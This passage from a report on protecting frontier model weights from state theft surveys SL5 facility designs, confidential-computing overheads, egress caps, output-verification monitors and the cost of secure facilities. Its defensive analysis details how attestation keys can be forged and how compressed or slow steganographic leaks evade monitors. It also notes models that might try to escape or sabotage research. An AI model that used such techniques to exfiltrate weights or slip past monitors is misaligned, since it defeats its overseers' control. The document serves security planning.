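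RAND also calls for formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a component does what its specification requires and nothing else. The proofs cover critical parts, including the rules for passing data between partitions. This is practical only for small components that rarely change, since each change can invalidate a proof. Keeping the software fixed therefore helps make the protection credible. It is also one of the operating limits that lead RAND to recommend the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

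*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar facility. Comer works at RAND, though the slides don't name the RAND design. Comer and Young began with the losses that a data centre must prevent and cut every process step and feature it could do without. Their design has special-purpose equipment, no networking, few people on site, restricted deliveries and a service that users can tolerate being slow or intermittent. Each cut saves some money on security. For instance, having fewer people on site means fewer people to vet. Custom equipment raises costs, because the engineering costs about the same for one facility as for 20, and a nonprofit that built only one would pay all of it.

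Comer and Young also conclude that starting from general-purpose systems and adding controls has "limited upside". The SL5 Standard takes essentially this approach, so their conclusion is in effect a criticism of it. They offer no tests in support, but the reasoning is sound for a facility that only runs models to answer questions. It is less useful to a lab that trains models, which needs general-purpose computing for much of its work.

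RAND's 2026 design for a facility that it says can be built today meets a narrower requirement than its 2024 SL5 benchmark, though the attackers are no weaker. The benchmark covered an organisation that develops models, with training runs, changing code and researchers who need the weights, whereas the design covers a finished model on fixed software. This difference explains most of the apparent contradiction with RAND (2024), which warned that some SL5 measures against the most capable states "aren't yet feasible".

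RAND's claim about what is possible "today" rests on parts that already exist and an argument that they will work together. RAND advises beginning detailed design and prototyping, so no red team has yet attacked a finished facility.

The larger difficulty for the example lab is that its weights spend months on the training cluster before they are finished. A state could steal them from there, or wait for a late checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through the run) that is almost as good as the finished model. An SL5 inference facility protects the model only once it arrives, so it makes more sense for an organisation that receives a finished model over a secure route and only wants to run it.

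### What isolation does to alignment research

A nonprofit would probably want its own frontier model for research that companies don't allow through their interfaces. Much alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, involves reading or altering a model's internal activity. A researcher might record the activity in one layer while the model lies, look for a pattern, suppress it and see whether the model still lies. They would then change a few lines of code and repeat the experiment.

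Thiergart and colleagues allow this work inside the weight enclave but ban interactive coding there. Every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. They don't say how long this should take. If it took the 24 hours that RAND requires at SL4 for changes to code that handles the weights, a series of 20 small experiments, each depending on the last, would take four working weeks instead of perhaps a day. Running many variations in one batch would help only when researchers can guess in advance which ones they will want.

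The checks on the processors may be a worse obstacle. A processor that accepts operations only in an approved order suits inference, which repeats the same sequence for every token, but interpretability work changes the sequence all the time. It also deliberately extracts information from inside the model, so a check has to distinguish a researcher's measurement from a thief's copying when both may use the same operations. The standard includes alignment research among the uses it supports, but Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether these checks, one of the standard's main hardware protections, are feasible for interpretability, training or fine-tuning.

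There are at least two ways to reduce the conflict:

- (a) Researchers can develop their methods on models that need no protection. The draft lets less dangerous models run outside the enclave, and an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 is close to the frontier. Only the finished experiment would have to go through signing.
- (b) The lab can approve one general tool and let researchers control it with settings, such as which layer to read and which pattern to suppress. New settings are data, so they need no new signature. The more kinds of experiment the tool allows, however, the closer it comes to a programming language, and the ban on interactive coding then means little.

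Option (a) probably helps most, but if most of the research works as well on open models, a donor may ask why the lab needs a secret model of its own. The best answer is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. That would justify a programme inside the enclave, but one much smaller than a lab of 200 people.

RAND's inference facility rules out more kinds of research. A lab could use it to test how a model responds to trick questions or whether it will help with a weapon, if the researchers can tolerate delays. Because the software is fixed, they couldn't do interpretability or fine-tuning unless the designers built in those functions at the start, and researchers rarely know before a facility is built exactly which experiments they will want to run.

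A tamper-resistant secure weight module, which doesn't yet exist, might eventually offer a compromise. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes one much like the sealed device that RAND had in mind in 2024. It would be accessible only through a minimal set of functions fixed in hardware, for inference "and potentially other functions". If those included reading and adjusting the model's internal activity, with a hard limit on the amount, researchers could do much of their work without anyone being able to take the model. Someone would have to persuade the designers to include these functions, because customers who only want answers have no use for them.

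Thiergart and colleagues point out that defences against a state overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to escape or sabotage research. A lab that studies dangerous behaviour in capable models needs containment anyway, so part of the cost of an isolated enclave would belong in its research budget.

The draft also protects research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, which could interfere with publishing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle for protecting methods, so that few people ever know a complete method. In a lab of 200, this could leave a researcher with only a handful of colleagues to discuss their work with. A nonprofit that plans to publish its safety methods could exempt them from protection, but it would need reviewers to decide which findings also make models more capable.

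### The cost of building one

Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, comes closest to giving a price. Nevo wants the US government to own full-scale SL5 facilities and run them through public-private partnerships, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Building them would cost "tens of billions" of dollars.

The sum is for construction, and Nevo doesn't break it down or say how many facilities it would pay for. It appears to include the data centres themselves, so it can't be read as the extra cost of securing an existing data centre. The proposal lists other work separately, such as rewriting insecure software, developing tamper-resistant hardware, improving staff screening and running quarterly attack exercises led by intelligence and military agencies. A private lab that wanted the same protection would have to pay for its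 own version of that work or wait for the government's. Even $20 billion, the least that "tens of billions" could mean, equals 40 years of the example lab's spending on computing.

Nevo would start much smaller, with a feasibility study that included a look at existing buildings that might be converted. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund small pilot facilities for inference but not for pretraining, the long first stage of training. The pilots would test the technology, train staff and serve government users. They could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was too dangerous to leave where it was. This emergency use might matter to a nonprofit, which could train at a lower security level and hand over a model that turned out more capable than expected, but a state might already have the weights by then.

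A nonprofit might also hope to use a government SL5 facility. The national laboratories let outside researchers apply for time on their equipment, and an SL5 facility could do the same for alignment research. Nevo's proposal doesn't guarantee this, and it limits physical access to vetted people needed to operate the facility.

The government has so far published only a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written for NIST as Special Publication 800-239. The comment period on this initial version ran from 27 July to 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and look for threats that the older guidance misses. They divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and find that the access zone does far more than it does in a supercomputer.

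The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. These make up most of what the SL5 Standard covers, and probably most of what a state-resistant facility costs beyond its computers. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft recommends encryption, strict access management and "sometimes physical air-gapping". The stated purpose of these measures is to keep training data untainted and lawful, rather than to prevent theft of the weights. A nonprofit may follow the guidance voluntarily and for free, but it couldn't design an SL5 building from it.

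The lack of settled rules matters because security can be hard to add later. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building it in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than retrofitting, and is sometimes the only option. The paper gives no figure for the saving, but the SL5 draft gives reasons to believe the general claim. A finished chip can't acquire a new root of trust, and a continuous shielded shell is much easier to build before the cables and cooling pipes go through the walls.

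A lab that builds early takes the opposite risk, that the specification will change after it has spent the money. The March draft leaves the shielding level and the size of the enclave undecided, so a lab that bought full shielding now might find that it needed less. The sensible early purchases are probably those that cost little and would be hard to change later, such as a site where all the processors fit in one building, and drawings that leave space for vestibules, guards and a shielded room.

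## Tests of hardware protection and limits on outgoing data

A facility that can withstand attacks by a state takes years to build, but a lab can buy processors with confidential computing today and can limit its outgoing data with something as simple as a slow cable. Researchers have measured how much confidential computing slows a model down, and others have broken its protections with cheap equipment. The argument for limiting outgoing data relies mostly on arithmetic, plus a few experiments on detecting data hidden in a model's answers.

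### How a chip hides weights from its operator

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how an Intel host and Nvidia's B200 processors keep a model's weights from whoever administers the server. With one addition for the lab's own key, the steps are:

1. The host's processor sets aside part of the server as a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts that part's memory with keys that the operating system and the administrator never hold.
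2. The AI processor starts in a protected mode. It encrypts its traffic with the host and with other AI processors, so a tap on the connections picks up nothing readable.
3. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This proof of what is running is called attestation.
4. The lab keeps its weights encrypted on disk and the decryption key on a separate server. That server releases the key only after it has checked the signature and matched the fingerprint to approved software.

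If an administrator alters the software, the fingerprint changes and the key never arrives. Attestation doesn't show that the approved software is safe, though. An approved program with a flaw that leaks weights would still have the right fingerprint and get the key.

### The measured slowdown

Calculations inside the AI processor run at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting data whenever it leaves a chip and from waiting for that data, so its size depends on how much a job communicates between chips.

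Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one H100, a GPU from the generation before the B200, and ran two small models with and without hardware protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, they report slowdowns of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, calculated relative to the speed with protection on. Relative to the unprotected speed, throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 percent. Protection also lowered the load at which the larger model reached its maximum, from 40 simultaneous requests to about 32.

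Asad and Grunseid used one machine with eight B200s and changed only the protection between runs. With standard software, the protection cut a single chip's throughput by more than a third, because it made the chip wait each time the chip passed a finished token to the host. Patched software removed nearly all of that loss. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which probably sells this kind of computing. They measured speed and did not audit security.

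*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) covers a less favourable job, in which one H100 kept swapping models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, so protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41 percent.

| Chips | Job | Cost of protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Running Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% of throughput | Wang and colleagues |
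| One H100 | Running Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% of throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Running several models in turn, with swapping | 31–41% of throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| One B200 | Running Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Running Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Under 1% at most loads, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
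| Four B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | 1.5% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same model, long answers | About 3% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters at 16 bits | 11–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
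| Eight B200s | Training the 41-billion model at 8 bits | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

A lab that loads a model and leaves it running can therefore expect to lose a few percent of performance on recent chips, if its engineers use the patched software. Loading slows from 51.6 gigabytes a second per chip to 3.5, so the example lab's 1-terabyte model, spread over eight chips, would take about 36 seconds to load rather than two or three. The delay hardly matters if the model is loaded once a day, but a researcher who tests a hundred altered copies would wait nearly an hour in total. The protection also disables the usual tools for timing and profiling code on the chip, because they could leak protected data.

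The evidence on training is thinner and has changed a lot. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protection made training on four chips 8.68 times slower on average. Training GPT-2-XL, an old and small language model, was 41.6 times slower, or about three times slower after the chips exchanged fewer, larger messages. But Nvidia had not yet released drivers for protected training on several chips, so the researchers imitated the encryption in software. The B200 figures come from real hardware and are the better guide, although the two papers divided the work among chips differently.

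Neither paper measured training across several machines, which any frontier model needs. Asad and Grunseid expect protected transfers between machines to be harder. On their system, protection blocks the direct route from the network card to the AI processor, so data has to go through both hosts. A new standard for connecting devices may restore the direct route, but their system didn't yet support it.

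Each 1 percent of extra computing would cost the example lab up to $5 million a year. If the lab spent its whole budget on training and the 13 percent figure held at scale, the extra computing would cost $65 million a year. The true figure could be much higher, so the lab would have to run its own test before committing to protected training.

### Cheap attacks by people who can touch the machine

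In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the latest confidential-computing processors from Intel and AMD. It requires physical access to the server and a device that captures data from its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the parts cost less than $1,000. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

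The attack recovers secret keys that a processor uses to sign attestations. With one of these keys, a thief can forge proof that approved software is running on protected hardware. The forgery also works for Nvidia's AI processors because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out in the SL5 draft, they rely on the host's processor as their anchor of trust. In the fourth step above, the lab's key server could accept the forged proof and send the key for the weights to a machine the thief controls.

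Intel (2025) replied that the technology is still not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. A lab that buys these processors has to assume the weakness will remain.

The equipment's price is within the budget that RAND gives an amateur, so the obstacle for a thief is getting physical access to the machine. Confidential computing is still worth having against a hacker who has taken over the host's software from abroad, or an administrator who never enters the machine room. It does much less against a technician who can open a server unobserved. If 40 of the lab's staff could log in to its servers and six could touch them, the protection would stop most of the 40 from simply copying the weights, but the six still could. The two-person rule and regular inspections are also worth paying for because of those six.

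If the key server accepts proof from any genuine processor, a thief who never enters the building might also be able to buy a server, extract its signing key, and use it to forge that proof. The lab should accept proof only from machines on its own list. This problem is harder for a lab that rents its machines, because the people with physical access work for somebody else.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

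A limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on the chip's ability to keep data secret. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes capping the total data that leaves the servers, so that even an attacker with full control of them could not extract the weights in a useful amount of time. Greenblatt estimated about a 60 percent chance that the idea would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees.

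The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. Stealing the example lab's 1 terabyte would take about 2.2 hours over a gigabit office connection, but about 93 days if outgoing data were capped at 1 megabit per second.

The lab can set the cap lower than that. If each of its 200 staff draws a million tokens a day from the model, at 4 bytes per token, the total is 0.8 gigabytes a day. With the cap set at that amount, stealing a terabyte would take 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years, even if every outgoing byte were stolen data. The model would probably be far behind the frontier by then. Staff would also notice long before then, because theft at that rate would use the whole cap and block the model's answers to them.

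A company can't cap its outgoing data below what it has to send its customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI outputs about 1 terabyte of text a day. With a cap at that level, a thief could copy out a 1-terabyte model in a day. The example lab has no customers, which makes this control about a thousand times stronger for it.

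Even so, 0.8 gigabytes a day is 292 gigabytes a year, almost six times the cap that RAND suggests for SL4. To meet the cap, the lab would have to ration how much data its staff can send out or compress the text to about a sixth of its size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that compression favours the defender, since language compresses much further than weights usually do. It also proposes having the most capable model give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text outside the protected area. That might suit staff who use the model as an assistant, but not those who study its internals.

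#### What a thief can do about the cap

A thief can also compress the weights, and can compress them further than an inference company can, because the company needs its compressed model to run fast while the thief can accept a file that takes a lot of computing to restore. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, report up to sixteenfold compression with little loss, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) puts the upper end at about a hundredfold. The table applies both ratios to the example lab's file.

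| Cap on outgoing data | Full file, 1 TB | Compressed 16 times, 62.5 GB | Compressed 100 times, 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |
| 0.8 gigabytes a day | 1,250 days | 78 days | 12.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes a year (RAND's SL4) | 20 years | 15 months | 73 days |

The last two columns are probably too pessimistic. Researchers often start from weights stored at 16 bits each, while the lab already stores its weights at 8, so a sixteenfold compression result might amount to only eightfold here. The thief would also have to use the entire allowance without anyone noticing. Still, a cap that appears to delay theft by years may delay it by only weeks, so the lab should choose its cap from the right-hand side of the table.

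Research data is harder to fit under a cap than text. If one layer of the model produces 10,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, recording that layer takes 20 kilobytes per token, or 5,000 times as much as the text. Exporting that recording for a million tokens would use 20 gigabytes, which is 25 days of the whole lab's allowance. If managers kept granting exceptions for files like that, the cap would do little to limit outgoing data.

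A limit on outgoing network data does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, a kind of theft that Greenblatt's essay sets aside. It also does not stop a person who can change the limit. At 1 gigabit per second, an insider who lifted the cap for one evening could copy out the full file in that time. Anthropic, which described its egress controls as preliminary in May 2025, lists two-party authorisation and change management among its other measures. The physical limit in RAND's SL4 benchmark goes further, because raising it would require installing something visible.

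A cap on outgoing data cannot stop the theft of very small secrets, such as an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long and fit in a single short message. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only the key to decrypt them.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by influencing which words the model chooses. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested using a second model to score how surprising each answer is and flag the odd ones. The filter could make many mistakes and still be useful, because even if the lab let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, stealing a 2-terabyte model that way would take 20,000 days. However, a careful thief can avoid being flagged by keeping the text looking normal.

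Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use a stricter check. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should make the same picks. The picks sometimes differ even when nobody is cheating, because small rounding differences can change the result when the choice is close.

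The researchers ran 500 prompts from a collection of real chats through four open models of roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, with answers of up to 500 tokens. At each position in an answer, they counted how many tokens the checker would accept. If it accepts N tokens, a thief can hide at most log₂ N bits there, so one acceptable token allows no hidden data and two allow one bit. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on how much anyone could leak through the choice of tokens, whatever method the thief uses.

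For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the ceiling was below 0.5 percent of the traffic, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. The example lab's 0.8 gigabytes a day could then carry at most 4 megabytes of stolen data. Stealing the full file would take 250,000 days, and even a copy compressed a hundredfold would take almost seven years. These estimates assume the result holds for a model over 30 times larger than any in the experiment.

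The paper gives the false alarm rate as under 1 in 100 in one place and as 1 in 10,000 in another. With 200 million tokens a day, the lab would have to deal with up to 2 million wrongly flagged tokens a day at the first rate, or 20,000 at the second. Checking an answer costs perhaps a third to a fifth as much as writing it, because the trusted server can process the finished answer in one pass. A company would check a random sample of its traffic, but the example lab could probably afford to check everything.

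*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a monitor that decides when to raise an alarm. On the four models they tested, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch is very weak evidence of exfiltration. The monitor therefore keeps a running score that starts at 1. An answer with a suspicious mismatch raises the score, an answer without one lowers it, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The rules keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to calibrate the monitor, and a research lab changes both often.

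They tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. It caught the simpler of two kinds of leak every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no alarms on streams without a leak. They also turned the 2025 checker into a simple alarm that went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. That alarm never caught the simpler leak and went off on nearly every stream without a leak. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine flagged tokens into an alarm, so the result is evidence against using their checker this way but doesn't undermine their upper limit on leaks.

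An attacker who knew more and leaked data more slowly did much better against the new monitor. On two of the four models, the monitor caught every stream at the fastest rate tested but few or none at the slowest. On the other two, it caught almost no streams at any speed. Both of those, like Kimi K3, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to conclude that this design caused the poor results.

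The leaks that got through were very slow. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest one that the monitor never caught carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, all of the example lab's traffic would leak about 0.76 megabytes a day, and the full file would take some 3,600 years to get out. If a company sent out a terabyte of text a day, the file would take under three years, or about two months with sixteenfold compression. But a 32-byte key would get out in fewer than 9,000 tokens, which is a few long answers. The test was also short, at 250 answers of 500 tokens, which the example lab would produce in about a minute. A longer test might catch some of the leaks that this one missed.

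These experiments test only one barrier. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief can't steal a drive, send data through channels such as the timing of replies, or tamper with the logs or the checker. They say that the method isn't enough on its own. An intelligence service with a year to work could go after a backup or recruit the person who runs the checker, so a 100 percent detection rate in these experiments doesn't mean the method would always stop such an operation. The checker also needs its own copy of the weights, which the lab would have to guard as closely as the original.

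## Prices on record for comparable secure facilities

Limits on outgoing data are among the cheaper controls. Most of a security bill goes on staff, rooms and well-run computer systems, and other organisations already pay for those. RAND's 2024 study gives no prices, but its benchmarks refer to government standards that do have some:

- At SL3, RAND refers to NIST SP 800-171, a list of requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, and to Level 3 of CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking that defence contractors meet such requirements.
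- At SL4, it refers to FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services.
- At SL5, it asks for protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI, the category for the most closely held US intelligence, which people handle inside SCIFs.

Each price is closer to a minimum than to the full cost, because a lab that met the named standard would still have to meet the rest of RAND's benchmark for that level.

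### SL3: the Pentagon's estimate for CMMC Level 3

Level 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, by KPMG's count. Level 3 adds 24 measures from NIST SP 800-172, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024). The Pentagon chose the extra measures to reduce the risk from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who try several routes. RAND places the same standard at SL3, the level for criminals and insiders, so it apparently expects less of these measures than the Pentagon does.

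In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), the US Defense Department estimated that the 24 extra measures would cost a larger organisation $21.1 million to set up and $4.12 million a year to maintain. A small one would spend $2.7 million and $490,000 a year. The formal Level 3 assessment costs far less, at $39,021 for a larger organisation and $9,050 for a small one. Including the required Level 2 certificate, the first three years would cost about $33.6 million for a larger organisation and $4.3 million for a small one.

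The department's own procurement and assessment specialists estimated the set-up and maintenance costs from their judgement rather than from companies' accounts. They had little experience to draw on, because the department expects few contractors to need Level 3. In its worked examples, only five larger organisations and 45 small ones seek certification in the second year. After companies complained that the estimates for an earlier version of CMMC were too low, the department allowed for more preparation time, outside consultants and higher labour rates. Those changes mostly affect the cost of assessment, which was already a small part of the total.

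The estimate also leaves out the 110 basic requirements. Contractors have had to meet those since the end of 2017, so the department treated the money as already spent, but a new nonprofit would still have to pay for them. If each basic requirement cost a larger organisation as much as each of the 24 extra ones, the 110 would cost about $97 million. That is probably far too high, because the extra requirements are more demanding and many of the basic ones are things any competent IT department does.

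#### Is the example lab small or large?

The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight. The department gives small organisations the lower one because it expects them to have simpler systems and to hire outside firms to run them. The example lab has only 200 staff, but it spends $500 million a year on computing and runs a cluster that few large contractors could match. The larger estimate is therefore safer for any measure that has to cover the cluster. Under that estimate, setup costs about 4 percent of one year's computing budget, and each year after that costs 0.8 percent.

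A contractor may apply to certify only an isolated part of its network, which can save a lot of money if the sensitive files are on a few machines. The lab would save less this way, because most of its computers are used to hold and train the model.

Neither estimate includes the security team in RAND's benchmark. The yearly sum covers recurring fees and the work of refreshing the technology. But the labour rates behind the estimates can help price the team. The department assumes that an experienced IT specialist on the payroll costs $97.49 an hour, including benefits, or about $203,000 for a year of 2,080 paid hours. At that rate, the small organisation's entire $490,000 would employ fewer than two and a half specialists for a year. The two dozen people RAND asks for at SL3 would cost about $4.9 million a year, which is more than the yearly sum for a larger organisation.

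Even that is probably low, since the lab would compete with AI companies for the same people. Contracting the work out would also be expensive, as the department's rate for outside providers is $260.28 an hour, or about $541,000 for a full-time year.

### SL4: what cloud companies paid for FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, sorts cloud services by how much harm a failure could do. Its High tier is for systems, such as those of police forces and hospitals, where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could have severe or catastrophic effects. An independent assessor tests the service, the provider fixes what the assessor finds, and a government body decides whether to authorise the service.

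The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked 13 cloud providers what authorisation had cost them. Eight gave estimates for 2020 to 2022, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (January 2024). The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. Sponsoring a provider through the process cost agencies $12,000 to $706,000 each time.

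The providers counted different costs. All of them included the assessor's fee, but four left out their own labour and contractors, and only three included the cost of changing their systems to meet the requirements. One provider's total of about $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee. A small business that also counted labour and changes to its infrastructure reported $3 million. Totals of the second kind are more useful to the example lab because they include the changes that make a system harder to break into.

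GAO didn't separate the costs by level, so there is no figure for High alone. Of the authorisations that the 24 largest agencies were using in April 2023, 17 percent were at the High level and 76 percent at the Moderate level. If the eight providers had a similar mix, most of the reported costs were for the less demanding Moderate level, and a High authorisation would cost more than the average.

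Several providers told GAO that they had to re-engineer services they had built for commercial customers. Two had to change how they encrypted data, and four had to run duplicate security functions in their commercial and government environments. A lab that designs its cluster for one set of users from the start would avoid the duplication.

The larger problem is that the cost of FedRAMP authorisation covers little of what SL4 requires, so SL4 has the weakest price evidence of the three levels. It excludes a hardware limit on outgoing data, an audit of the code inside graphics processors, and the security team of about 100 people that RAND describes. At the Pentagon's rate for an experienced IT specialist, the team would cost around $20 million a year, more than five times the highest authorisation cost any provider reported. Team members with experience of state-level attackers would cost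 more than that rate.

### SL5: rooms

A SCIF is easier to price because builders quote for it by the square foot. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran, puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones often at more than $1,000. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an early 2025 article in the trade magazine Area Development, gives a range of $350 to $1,000. These are rules of thumb, and neither source lists the projects behind them.

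If the 60 people at the example lab who use the isolated network every day each need 150 square feet, the space would total 9,000 square feet and cost $4.5 million to $9 million.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives a method for estimating how much more a SCIF costs than an ordinary office building. The user starts with the local price per square foot of ordinary offices, then multiplies it by factors for the SCIF's size, the threat, the shielding, the location and the labour available. Separate sets of factors cover construction and security during construction, which chiefly means people who watch the builders so that nobody plants a device in a wall.

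In the Corps's worked example, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States faces a low or medium threat and needs soundproofing but no radio shielding. The construction factors add up to 0.8, and the security factors, which cover watching the builders, add up to 0.9. These factors are multiplied by the cost of ordinary space, which was $252.40 per square foot. The SCIF therefore added about $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security, or $3.2 million for the whole area.

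That example is too mild for SL5, which assumes the most capable attackers and calls for shielding. With the Corps's factors for the highest threat category and a shielded room of the same size, construction adds 1.5 times the ordinary price and security adds 1.4 times:

extra cost per square foot = ordinary price × (1.5 + 1.4)

The guidance expired in 2014 and its dollar prices are out of date, but the ratios may still be useful. Assuming ordinary office space now costs $400 per square foot to build, the extra cost would be $1,160 per square foot, for a total of $1,560. The lab's 9,000 square feet would then cost about $14 million. This is well above the consultants' range, possibly because the quoted prices don't include supervision of the builders, or because typical SCIFs have less shielding than SL5 needs. The higher figure is safer for budgeting.

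The US Department of Defense updates its pricing guide for ordinary military buildings every year (DoD, 2026), but the standard prices exclude cybersecurity, the installation of intrusion detectors, design work and any protection against attack beyond the minimum. The guide's office price therefore leaves out most of the security that a secure office needs.

Prices may also rise. Area Development reported that the government was updating its SCIF rules in 2025, for the first time since 2010, to add more protection against leaking signals. Defence contractors needed plans for meeting the new rules by the end of that year, and generally have four or five years to carry them out. The lab would be hiring the same specialist builders as these contractors during those years.

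None of these figures is for a hall full of AI processors. Most SCIF space is for people at desks. A hall for a large cluster needs heavy power cables and cooling pipes, which require specially made openings wherever they pass through the shielding. At $1,000 per square foot, every 10,000 square feet of hall would add $10 million, excluding the cost of those openings and the computers.

### SL5: vetted staff and guards

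A lab without a classified contract can't simply get government clearances for its staff, so it would have to pay for the private vetting that the draft SL5 Standard proposes.

The Pentagon's rate for outside providers of IT security work is $260.28 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour investigation would cost about $10,400, and the 55 rescreenings a year that the draft standard would require for 60 people would cost around $570,000. This is a rough estimate, because the 40 hours are a guess and investigators may charge less. A private investigator also can't search an intelligence agency's files.

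Most of the yearly cost of a vetted workforce is probably for the staff who run the programme, take reports of foreign contacts and look into worrying behaviour. Three full-time people would cost about $610,000 a year at the rate for experienced IT specialists. The nonprofit would also lose some good recruits, because some researchers will refuse the interviews and the travel rules.

RAND calls for armed guards on duty at all times at SL5. Staffing one post for all 8,760 hours in a year takes about five full-time guards, allowing for holidays and sickness. At an assumed $60 an hour for an armed guard, including benefits and supervision, a post costs about $526,000 a year. A single guard who leaves to answer an alarm leaves the door unwatched. A second post would prevent this and bring the total to a little over $1 million a year.

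The expense would burden the lab less than the restrictions on its research. Rooms for 60 people cost $14 million at the higher estimate, which is about what the lab spends on computing in ten days. A year of guards costs less than one day of computing.

The table collects the published prices. The hourly rate is a component that the Pentagon used in its CMMC estimates.

| Item | Price | Year | Source | Level it informs |
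|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 3 measures, larger organisation | $21.1 million once, then $4.12 million a year | 2024 | Federal Register | SL3 |
| CMMC Level 3 measures, small organisation | $2.7 million once, then $490,000 a year | 2024 | Federal Register | SL3 |
| CMMC Level 2 certification, three years | $104,670 (small) to $117,768 (larger) | 2024 | Federal Register | SL3 |
| Experienced IT specialist on the payroll | $97.49 an hour | 2024 | Federal Register | SL3 to SL5 |
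| FedRAMP authorisation, cost to the provider | $300,000 to $3.7 million | 2020–2022 | GAO | SL4 |
| FedRAMP authorisation, cost to the sponsoring agency | $12,000 to $706,000 | 2020–2022 | GAO | SL4 |
| SCIF construction | About $500 per square foot if large, often over $1,000 if small or complex | 2026 | Plante Moran | SL5 |
| SCIF construction | $350 to $1,000 per square foot | 2025 | Area Development | SL5 |
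| Extra cost of a SCIF over an ordinary office, low threat, no shielding | About $429 per square foot | 2012 | U.S. Army Corps of Engineers | SL5 |

### The seal of approval needs a government customer

A nonprofit can follow all of these standards, but it may be able to get certified only to the lowest. Adamo Security, a SCIF contractor, tells clients that accreditation requires a government sponsor, normally the agency that gave them a classified contract. Under the process GAO described, a cloud provider had to be selected by a joint government board or sponsored by an agency, and four providers said sponsors were hard to find. A Pentagon assessment centre carries out CMMC Level 3 assessments itself and warns that its resources may limit scheduling, so it is unlikely to make time for a lab that does no defence work.

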